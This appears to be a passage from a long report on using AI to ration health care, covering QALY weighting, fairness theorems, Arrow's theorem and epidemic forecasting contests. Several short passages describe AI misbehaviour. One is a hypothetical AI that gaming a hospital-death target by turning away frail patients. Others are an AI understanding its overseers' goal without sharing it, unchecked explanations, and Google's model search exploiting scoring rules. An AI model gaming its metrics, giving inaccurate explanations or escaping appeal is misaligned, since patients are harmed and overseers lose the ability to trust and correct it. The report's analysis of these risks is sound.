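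The lottery never gets a higher W than the better of the two choices, because its expected score is the average of the scores for treating A and treating B. The economist Peter Diamond raised a version of this problem in 1967. If two patients are identical, W is the same whether a doctor picks one or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin is fairer. The philosopher John Broome argues that both patients have an equal claim to the drug, and that when only one can have it, an equal chance comes closest to satisfying both claims. Health systems seldom use lotteries, though *Lottery or Triage?* describes how Oregon used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A widely cited article early in the COVID-19 pandemic recommended random selection between patients with similar prognoses.

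### What the weight on the worse off changes

*Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) applies Atkinson's function to the NHS bowel cancer screening programme, which posts tests to people aged 60 to 74. People in poor areas are less likely to return them. The paper compares no screening, standard screening, a £3.50 reminder for everyone, and a £7 reminder only for people in the poorest areas and in areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent.

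No screening and standard screening could be ruled out without choosing a value for e, because every group in the model did at least as well with the universal reminder, and some did better. Compared with the targeted reminder, the universal one produced about 1,000 more QALYs in a population of a million but left health less equal. The universal reminder ranked higher if e was below 8, and the targeted one ranked higher above that. Surveys have put the English public's e at about 11, which would favour the targeted reminder.

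The result also depended on who lost out when the NHS moved money from other services to pay for screening. Asaria and colleagues had no good evidence on this, so they assumed that everyone shared the loss equally. When they assumed that the least healthy group bore all of it, no screening came out best at e = 30. A superintelligence with good records might find out who bears the loss, and that could matter as much as a better estimate of e.

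Using a value of e from one decision in another would be risky. Atkinson's function weights a worse-off person's next QALY, relative to a better-off person's, by the ratio of the better-off person's lifetime QALYs to the worse-off person's, raised to the power e. Men in England's least deprived areas had about 72 QALYs and men in the most deprived about 60, so at e = 11 a QALY for the second group counts about 7 times as much. In the drug example, where the groups start from 50 and 30, it counts about 275 times as much. Group B would then get all 100 courses even if the drug gave each of its patients only five weeks of full health, and group A would miss out on 1,000 QALYs. Survey respondents who said they cared about the gap between rich and poor areas probably did not mean to endorse that allocation.

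The weight a group receives also depends on how analysts measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* reports that at e = 10 the weight on England's most deprived group ranged from 4.8 to 21.7 across measures. There is also no agreement on what being worse off means. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which tests AI agents that divide medical resources, gives extra weight to patients with low social standing, who don't always have the fewest lifetime QALYs.

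Even keeping e fixed is a value judgement. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) lets concern about inequality vary with how well off people are. In one version, doctors share ventilators more equally when there are plenty, but prioritise the patients most likely to survive when ventilators become scarce enough. The opposite assumption, that the worst off should count for more in a crisis, is just as mathematically consistent.

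The stakes are smaller for most routine decisions. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* calculated how far concern for inequality would move the cost-per-QALY threshold for 1,336 diseases in England. With a medium level of concern, the threshold rose by 10% or more for about a tenth of the diseases and fell by that much for only two.

### Objections to maximising QALYs

The best-known objection concerns disability. Suppose an operation would give either of two patients ten more years of life. One is otherwise in full health, and the other uses a wheelchair and has a quality weight of 0.7. The operation would produce 10 QALYs for the first patient and 7 for the second, so an AI that maximised QALYs would save the first. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because the second patient is already disabled and then gets lower priority for treatment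 because of it. In 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

Defenders of NICE can reply that it judges a treatment for everyone with a condition and does not rank individual patients. That defence would not cover an AI that ranked individuals by QALYs. The weights could instead ignore disability, but then a cure for paralysis would yield no QALYs. A more careful version counts every added year of life equally and still gives credit for improving health. This protects the patient in the wheelchair, but a drug that adds five years of constant nausea then scores as well as one that adds five comfortable years. I think no choice of weights can avoid both problems, since one comes from counting quality during added years and the other from ignoring it.

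Age raises a different problem. The same cure might yield 60 QALYs for a 20-year-old and 10 for a 75-year-old, so ranking patients by QALYs gained looks like discrimination against the old. One reply is that the older patient has already had most of a normal lifespan, often called a "fair innings". *A flexible formula for incorporating distributive concerns into cost-effectiveness analyses* (Haaland, Lindemark and Johansson, 2019) supports giving weight to lifetime health, partly because an equal distribution of gains can still leave lifetime health unequal. Age is also unlike race, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, though not those who were already 75 when it began. Harris objects that someone of 75 may want to go on living just as much as someone of 20.

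A third objection is that many small benefits can outweigh a life. If curing a headache is worth 0.001 QALYs, curing 50,001 headaches counts for more than saving a person who would live 50 more years in full health. Similarly, in 1990 a draft list of Medicaid priorities in Oregon ranked dental caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, and officials reworked the list. Raising e would not solve the problem, because enough small benefits to badly off people could still outweigh a life.

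Some philosophers would weigh benefits against each other only if they are comparable in size. On this view, preventing headaches could never outweigh preventing a death, but saving many people from paralysis might. It is hard to say where to draw the line. If enough broken fingers can outweigh a lost hand, and enough lost hands can outweigh a death, it seems odd that no number of broken fingers can outweigh a death. Health systems also routinely accept such trades. The NHS, for example, pays for hip replacements with money that could have saved some lives.

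### Why fair predictions conflict

To estimate who will benefit, an AI first has to predict who is ill or will become ill. A prediction can be fair to groups in several senses, but usually not in all of them at once.

The dispute began with COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that the first finding followed from the second because the groups reoffended at different rates. Her formula applies equally to a medical test:

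FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate p is the share of a group that has the disease. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive result who are ill. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people who test negative, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people who test positive.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each take a test. In both groups, 80% of positive results are correct (a PPV of 0.8) and the test misses 20% of ill people (an FNR of 0.2). In the first group, 400 people have the disease. The test finds 320 of them, and since these must be 80% of all positive results, it also gives 80 false alarms among the 600 healthy people, or 13.3%. In the second group, 200 people have the disease. The test finds 160 of them and gives 40 false alarms among the 800 healthy people, or 5%. If every positive result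 leads to a biopsy, a healthy person in the first group is more than twice as likely to have an unnecessary one.

The AI could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5%, but if the PPV stayed at 0.8, the test would find only 120 of the group's 400 ill people and miss 280 instead of 80.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that among people in each group with a score of, for example, 30%, about 30% have the disease. The second requires the average score of ill people to be the same in both groups, and the third requires this for healthy people.

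The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group must add up to the number of ill people in it. If healthy people have an average score of x and ill people an average of y, then:

(1 − p)x + py = p

If the two conditions on averages hold, x and y are the same for both groups. With base rates of 40% and 20%, the equations are 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is true whether a doctor, a questionnaire or a superintelligence assigns the scores.

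A superintelligence would come closer to perfect prediction than any existing system. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows why that would help. It adds up a score's violations of the three conditions, weighting each by the number of people it affects. If the score is calibrated across the whole population, the total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the disease is spread between the groups. Halving the error therefore halves the total. Some violations can cancel out in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that every violation is small. Some error would probably remain, because whether a person gets ill next year depends partly on chance events that have not happened yet.

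People may also accept small differences between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used five real datasets to look for models whose error rates and PPV were nearly equal across groups, and found many even when base rates differed moderately. In the example above, the gap in false alarms is 8.3 percentage points, which would be acceptable if officials allowed 10 points but not if they allowed 5.

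Another response is that some of the conditions have little to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above half. This seems perfectly fair, but the algorithm makes more mistakes in a room that happens to contain more coins with chances close to half. In one room it wrongly predicts tails for 40% of the coins that land heads, compared with 10% in the other, even though half the coins in each room land heads. Of the conditions Hedden considers, the algorithm meets only calibration.

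The argument is convincing about the algorithm, but patients are not randomly assigned to rooms. A test may be less accurate for one ethnic group because researchers collected less data on it, and unequal error rates are a good reason to check for this. Calibration also has a weakness, because a patient belongs to many groups at once. A score calibrated for women and for older people may not be calibrated for older women.

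Which condition matters most depends on how the prediction is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further checks, while a doctor who applies one cut-off to everyone needs a calibrated score. An AI running a whole health system would make both kinds of prediction, so no single definition of fairness would suit all its work.

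### What Arrow's theorem adds

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can choose the objective. If people disagree about it, one solution is to combine their views. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about the limits of doing so.

Suppose three citizens rank three priorities for new spending. The first prefers cancer care, then maternity care, then mental health. The second prefers maternity care, then mental health, then cancer care. The third prefers mental health, then cancer care, then maternity care. By two votes to one, cancer care beats maternity care, maternity care beats mental health, and mental health beats cancer care. An AI that followed the majority on each pair would have no first choice, because each priority loses to another.

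Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

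Arrow's theorem covers every method that uses rankings alone, so even a superintelligence could not find such a method that avoids the problem. Rankings do not record that one citizen cares slightly about mental health while another's child is suicidal. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) notes that theories of fair allocation escape Arrow's result by using more information. Atkinson's function does so by assuming that a QALY for one person is comparable with a QALY for another, and the difficulty is then to justify that comparison.

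Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, accepts the theorem but argues that people misread it as proof that no voting system can be fair. Someone who misreads it this way might conclude that democratic control of an AI's goals is impossible, so experts or the AI may as well choose them. But voting can work well when disagreement has a simple structure. If people disagree only about the value of e, and each person prefers values closer to their own, the middle person's choice beats every alternative in a majority vote. Cycles become possible again when people must also decide how to treat age, disability and small benefits.

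### How a flawed proxy goes wrong

Even after people agree on an objective, an AI can only work with what it can measure. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target.

Suppose officials want patients to live longer and tell an AI to reduce deaths in hospital. At first the AI finds real improvements, such as treating sepsis sooner and preventing infections. As these run out, the easiest way to lower the number may be to send dying patients home or refuse to admit frail ones. Hospital deaths keep falling, but people die elsewhere, including some whom hospital care would have saved. A stronger AI soon finds harmful options that a weaker one might never have found, and it can carry them out in every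 hospital at once.

Proxies can also mislead when nobody games them, because the more plans an AI compares, the more it will tend to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose the plans are all equally good, and the AI's estimate of each plan's benefit is typically wrong by about 100 QALYs in either direction. The plan that looks best will seem about 150 QALYs better than it is if the AI compares 10 plans, and about 320 QALYs better if it compares 1,000.

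A good statistician can correct for random errors by trusting extreme estimates less, and a superintelligence would surely do the same. That correction does not help when the target itself leaves something out. Obermeyer and colleagues audited an American algorithm with this kind of flaw. It used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

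A superintelligence would probably understand what the officials meant, but it could understand their goal without sharing it. A salesperson on commission may know that the company wants satisfied customers and still sell them things they don't need. The AI's builders would have to make it act on the officials' intention even when that gave a worse score, and they would need a way to check that they had succeeded.

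### Reserved shares

If no single score captures everything people care about, they can limit what the AI does to raise the score, for example by reserving shares of a scarce supply for certain groups. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2024), by the economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez, proposes dividing the supply into categories, each with its own order of priority. A hospital could reserve some ventilators for health workers and some for disadvantaged patients, and leave the rest for whoever would benefit most.

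In the drug example, officials could reserve 30 courses for group B and let the AI maximise QALYs with the other 70. The result is 700 + 240 = 940 QALYs, 60 fewer than giving everything to A. People would then have to agree on the number 30 instead of on e, which may be easier to negotiate.

The order in which the hospital fills the categories also matters. Suppose there are 100 doses, 20 of them reserved for health workers, and 40 health workers want one. Twenty of these workers are at high enough medical risk to qualify for the 80 open doses anyway. If the hospital fills the reserved places first, the 20 high-risk workers take them, the open doses go to other people, and only 20 workers get a dose. If it fills the open places first, the high-risk workers get open doses, the other 20 get the reserved ones, and all 40 are covered. Both orders reserve 20% of the doses, so an AI or an official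 could double a group's share without changing the published percentage. The order therefore has to be public too.

Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) sets out the wider approach, advising economists to identify an institution's aims and change only the rules that get in the way. A lottery can also be combined with priorities. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include three of the four economists behind the reserve proposal, describes such a lottery. If each patient in group B had a 60% chance of the drug and each patient in group A a 40% chance, the expected total would be 880 QALYs and every patient would have some chance of treatment.

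### Acting under moral uncertainty

An AI could also assign probabilities to several moral views. Philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested weighting how good an action is on each view by how likely that view is to be true.

Suppose the AI is 60% confident that e should be 0 and 40% confident that it should be 1. On the first view, treating A is better by 200 QALYs. On the second, treating B is better by 5.4 units of the logarithmic score. To compare these, the AI needs an exchange rate. If it assumes that both views value a QALY equally for someone who has 50, then 5.4 units are worth about 270 QALYs. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 120 for A and 108 for B, so A gets the drug. If it instead assumes that they value a QALY equally for someone who has 60, the figure for B rises to 130 and B gets the drug. Neither exchange rate is obviously correct, so the disagreement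 about e becomes a less visible disagreement about the exchange rate.

A more modest method is to report the value of e at which two policies are equally good. *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* (2026) explains how analysts can calculate this value without knowing what value society prefers. For the drug, a minister would learn that A is better if e is below 0.46 and B is better if it is above. Many people who disagree about the exact value of e would still agree about the drug.

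### Fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from the assumption that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about rationing. Their theory, accountability for reasonableness, asks how an institution can make decisions that people who lose out still have reason to accept. It has four conditions:

- The institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
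- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
- People can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

An AI that gives advice or makes bounded decisions could meet all four conditions. It might do better than a committee on the first, since it could explain each decision to each patient in plain language. But an explanation that satisfies a patient may not describe what produced the decision, so publishing explanations would not be enough without some way to check that they are accurate. An AI with full authority would fail the fourth condition, because nobody could make it hear an appeal.

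Critics object that the theory does not settle who counts as fair-minded, and that a fair procedure can still reach a terrible decision. A committee might publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still give too little to people with severe mental illness because few of them appealed. Daniels and Sabin's conditions are therefore more useful for deciding who may choose e than for setting its value.

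### Is there a correct answer to find?

Some ways of rationing treatment are plainly wrong, even if no single way is correct. If the hospital let its 100 courses expire, some patients would be worse off and nobody would be better off, which is what Bostrom and colleagues mean by an inefficient outcome. A superintelligence could find much waste that is less obvious, and removing it would require little agreement about ethics.

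Shared principles can sometimes settle which method to use. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* turned a prominent ethical framework for COVID-19 into formal axioms and proved that exactly one method of dividing vaccines satisfied them all. No one had been using that method. An AI could do this kind of work very well, but the proof is no reason for someone who rejects the framework to accept the method.

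Better knowledge can also make a choice harder. In *AI, Wicked Problems, and Health Care Distributive Justice*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Leonard Fleck discusses CAR T-cell therapy, a treatment for advanced blood cancers that costs $475,000, not counting complications. About 30% of patients die within a year despite the treatment, and the others gain one to four years. Doctors cannot now tell who will die, so they can treat everyone without knowingly wasting money. Fleck expects AI to identify, with 90% confidence, the patients who will not survive the year.

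Suppose a health system has 1,000 such patients and refuses treatment to the 300 whom the AI identifies. It saves about $140 million, which could pay for care that gives uninsured people decades of life. But about 30 of the 300 would have survived the year, and no one will know which ones. A superintelligence might reduce that number to 3, but the health system would still have to decide whether it may refuse a dying patient a few more months to help strangers.

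Whether that question has a correct answer depends on whether there are moral facts, which philosophers have not settled. If there are, a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them, but patients would find it hard to tell whether it had. Doctors could check the AI's prediction that a drug would add ten QALYs by following the patients who took it. But if the AI said that the true value of e was 0.4, group B would lose the drug, and its patients could not check that value with a trial.

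## Outbreak forecasts scored against what happened

Anyone can check a flu forecast by waiting a few weeks, so forecasting is the part of running a health system in which AI has the longest public record.

In this field, "prediction" can mean forecasting a disease that comes back every year, detecting a new pathogen soon after it appears, or anticipating a pandemic years ahead. The evidence is strong for the first, thin for the second and almost absent for the third.

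### How to score a forecast

A hospital that expects 100 flu patients also needs to know whether 150 is plausible, so forecasters give ranges with probabilities. An 80% interval of 80 to 120 admissions means the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of fewer than 80 and a 10% chance of more than 120.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to score such forecasts. The score for one interval is:

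score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside it. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each admission beyond either end adds 10 points to the score, and lower scores are better.

Suppose 130 patients arrive. The interval of 80 to 120 is 40 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 40 plus a penalty of 100, or 140. A wider interval of 60 to 140 contains the outcome and scores 80. If 100 patients had arrived, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 40 against 80.

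Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their true beliefs. Raising the upper end of the range by one admission always adds 1 penalty point, but it removes 10 if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, so the forecaster should stop when she puts that chance at 10%.

Forecasting hubs collect many such intervals on a shared site, where teams submit forecasts in the same format by the same deadline, before anyone knows the outcome. The best known is FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the 2024–25 season, the CDC asked each team for 23 percentiles for each of 53 places at three horizons, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. That comes to 3,657 numbers a week from each team. The 23 percentiles give a middle estimate and 11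 intervals, and the weighted interval score combines the errors of all of them. Big states produce bigger scores than small ones, so a score means little unless compared with another model's score for the same places and weeks.

### From Google Flu Trends to FluSight

In 2008 Google began estimating current flu levels from search queries, because official figures took a week or two to arrive. Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the CDC's. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. The review *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* attributes the errors to seasonal bias and overfitting, which means matching noise in past data. Many searches rise every winter whether or not flu is spreading, so a model built on them can fit past winters well and then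 fail when a pandemic starts in spring.

FluSight began in 2013, and its deadlines make this kind of failure visible. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons of entries and found that no type of model was consistently best. When the target was doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine-learning models and models of how infection spreads, but that advantage faded after the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part. The CDC's ensemble forecast, which combined many models' forecasts, was among the top performers every year.

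*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this ensemble with a baseline that repeats last week's number. The table gives average scores for states and territories.

| Season | CDC ensemble | Baseline | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 62 | 85 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92% |
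| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91% |

The CDC's ensemble forecast is the median of the teams' forecasts. It beat the baseline easily, but its intervals were too narrow in all three seasons. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to teams that had done well in recent weeks. In each season, some version of this helped, but the best version changed from season to season. In 2022–23, one weighted national ensemble scored about three and a half times as badly as the plain median.

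Combining models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to be wrong together. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, note that the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, although nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. If N models are unbiased and equally good, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

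√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging 28 models with independent errors reduces the typical error by 81%. Dudley and Eisenberg give a larger figure for this ideal case because they divide the error itself by 28, but averaging divides only the squared error by 28. They measured an average correlation of about 0.6 among COVID-19 case models. At that level, averaging 28 models reduces the error by 22%, and a thousand would hardly do better. Most teams use the same few kinds of data, so adding a model with a new source of information helps the ensemble more than adding a more sophisticated one.

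### Software that writes forecasting models

Building a good forecasting model used to take an expert team months or years. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) automates much of that work. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes the method. *Nature* published the research in May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced.

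ERA starts with a description of the task and a way to score the results. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to get a better score. A search procedure chooses which versions to develop further, mostly promising ones but sometimes neglected ones, so the system can abandon an approach that has stopped improving. Researchers can also supply ideas from published papers.

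Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model using data from the previous six weeks, then forecast the current week and the next three. Its average score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble. ERA also rebuilt eight human teams' methods from short public descriptions, and six of the new versions beat the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the human teams had used.

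### How later data leaked into the test

ERA made its forecasts in that test after the season was over, which gave it an advantage over the human teams. Hospitals send in reports late and correct old ones. If a state first counts 60 admissions for last week and late reports raise the figure to 100, a team working at the time has to forecast from the 60. The next week is much easier to forecast with the corrected figure, which is available to a program tested a year later.

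For *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) got the forecasts from Google and sorted them by how much the latest available figure was later revised. Ratios below 1 favour Google.

| Later change in the latest figure | Google's score ÷ CDC ensemble's score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
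| All forecasts | 0.89 |

Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for 20% of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked revisions explain virtually all of the 11% improvement. The 8% advantage in the second row fits that conclusion less well, but a 5% change in a large state can still be a lot of patients. When they sorted cases by the change in the number of admissions instead of the percentage change, Google's advantage was only 2% across all cases where the figure changed by 10 or fewer admissions.

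Matching the CDC ensemble was still a good result for software that wrote its own models. But the leak's effect was as large as the whole reported gain, so other tests on old data deserve the same suspicion. For example, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports accuracy close to the FluSight ensemble's, but acknowledges that using finalised data biased the comparison.

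### The live trial of 2025–26

Google then entered the contests in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial covering influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is most dangerous to babies and older people. The system wrote many different models for each disease, and the team combined them into an ensemble, whereas in the earlier test ERA had picked one model at a time.

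Google submitted flu forecasts every week from November 2025, for every state and up to four weeks ahead, and later joined the hubs for the other two diseases. Nobody had the revised data yet, so it could not leak into the forecasts. Martinson and colleagues found that Google's ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that it ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. By August, Bracher and Funk reported that it had topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. Their assessment is more credible because they had found the flaw in the earlier test.

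Nicholas Reich, who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, consults on Google's project and co-authored the paper. This conflict of interest is limited because FluSight's forecasts are public and other researchers can recompute the scores. The RSV result is harder to interpret because Google had a weaker ensemble to beat. About 30 teams forecast flu in 2024–25, while CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* shows a week in which only four groups contributed hospital forecasts.

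The trial also produced a small example of Goodhart's law. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that the search exploited some scoring rules, and that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. On that scale, forecasting 100 admissions when 200 occur is as bad as forecasting 1,000 when 2,000 occur. They also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to follow a scientific theory did so.

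Bracher and Funk point out that rankings can change a lot from year to year, so one season does not prove that AI-written models will always win. The more lasting benefit may be that good forecasts no longer need a specialist team. *Chronos-2* (2026) tested a general model for data that change over time, without training it on the task first. When forecasting further ahead, the model beat the European hub's ensemble, especially for acute respiratory infections. A region that has never employed a disease modeller could use such a model if it has records to feed in.

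### When the disease changes

Forecasts a few weeks ahead work well partly because next week usually resembles this one, but a new variant can break that pattern. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, replayed US COVID-19 data from June 2021 to December 2022 and asked language models to sort each state's coming hospital trend into five categories, from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. A model with no way to learn from its mistakes was right 64% of the time while the BA.2 variant was dominant and 43% of the time under BA.5. EpiEvolve, which recorded its errors and drew lessons from them, fell from 69% to 56%. It took two weeks to recover after a change of variant, compared with five for the other model, but it still had to get some forecasts wrong before it could learn from them.

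Forecasts for a whole season are harder. In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined winter peak of hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV to be within 20% of the previous year's. It was, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, which put the peak at 16.6 per 100,000 people, compared with 19.5 the year before. The forecasts for individual diseases were less accurate. The CDC had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to the previous year's or higher, but it was less than half as high, and RSV peaked in late February instead of December or January. The forecast was accurate enough for a hospital to plan its total number of beds, but may not have been for deciding when to staff a children's ward for RSV.

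Forecasters can also be far too confident about a well-understood disease. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025), users of the forecasting site predicted 721 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% interval of 306 to 1,572. Outbreaks kept growing, and by March the estimate had risen to 5,326, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026).

### Detecting a new pathogen

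Forecasters have no data from past seasons for a new pathogen, so automated systems look for unusual reports. HealthMap, started at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and other web pages. BlueDot, a Canadian company, combines similar reports with data on air travel. The WHO's system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), gathers public reports for analysts to assess.

HealthMap, BlueDot and EIOS all picked up the outbreak in Wuhan within about a day of each other. HealthMap sent an alert on 30 December 2019 but rated its seriousness only three out of five. BlueDot warned its clients the next day, and EIOS picked up a report from ProMED, an email network with human editors. Doctors in Wuhan had already noticed the cluster and sent samples to laboratories. The software spread the news quickly, but it depended on people noticing the outbreak and writing about it first.

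A system needs data from inside hospitals to detect outbreaks before the news reports them. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* describes an AI that reads the text of chest scan reports to find clusters of unexplained pneumonia. In a simulation, its case counts had a correlation of 0.90 with the real ones. The paper states that this does not establish that the system could give early warning. Counts that rise on the same day as the real cases would correlate almost perfectly with them but give no warning.

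The best real-time results concern diseases that doctors already know. In *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026) combined Google searches with official data for flu-like illness, flu and RSV in all 50 US states. From August 2024 through the 2024–25 season, their system detected 98% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and 97% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its alarms were correct. This is much better than Google Flu Trends did. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent that, in a single case study, detected the rise of a past outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a known intestinal infection, before the official notice.

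These success rates would not carry over to a new pathogen, because flu comes to every state every winter and dangerous new pathogens are very rare. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 cities, and there is one such outbreak among them every ten years. Even if the system raises a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 city-weeks, it will produce 520 false alarms for each real outbreak.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. If it triggers a laboratory test, 520 false alarms add about one test a week, which a health service could easily afford, but if it closes a city, they cause 520 needless closures. An AI could therefore have the power to order tests on weak evidence long before anyone had reason to let it close a city on the same evidence.

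### Predicting a pandemic years ahead

Forecasters can learn from thousands of outcomes in a flu season, but they have very few pandemics to score their forecasts against. The world has had only five fast-spreading respiratory pandemics since 1918, four of influenza and one of COVID-19.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at 2%, another puts it at 4%, and the second is right. In most years there is no pandemic, which both thought likely, so it would take about 290 years on average for the outcomes to favour the second forecaster by ten to one. A superintelligence might estimate the risk far better than people can, by understanding which animal viruses are close to infecting humans. It could build a record on shorter questions, such as which farms will have bird flu next year. But a good record on farms would not show that its pandemic estimate was right, and governments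 would have to decide how much to spend on vaccine factories without being able to check that estimate.

### What limits accuracy

Better AI should reduce the forecast errors that come from weak models, but other errors would remain no matter how intelligent the forecaster was, unless somebody also changed what it could observe.

Missing data is the simplest case. If tests find 100 cases, there may be 200 infections, of which half are recorded, or 1,000, of which a tenth are. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly forecasts for New Zealand's 2025 winter that predicted reported cases and left the true number of infections unknown. That works for planning beds if the reported share stays steady. It would not work for a new disease that had killed five people, because the death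 rate would be 2.5% with 200 infections and 0.5% with 1,000. Testing a random sample of people would show which figure was closer, and an AI could help choose whom to test, as the Greek system Eva did with travellers, but someone would still have to collect the swabs. Reporting can also get worse over time. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that lower reporting by hospitals could make its forecasts less valid.

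Delays come from both paperwork and biology. *Multisource Early Warning Framework Integrating Regional Pathogen Surveillance and Baidu Index Data*, a study of Beijing, lists delays in seeking care, diagnosis, reporting and combining data. In New Zealand, the final record for a patient discharged on 1 July may not arrive until 21 August. An AI that coded records immediately could remove that wait. But Plank and colleagues assume that COVID-19 patients reach hospital about six days after infection. If infections double every three days, they will have quadrupled by then. Wastewater monitoring or wider testing could reveal these infections before patients reach hospital, which better analysis of hospital records could not do.

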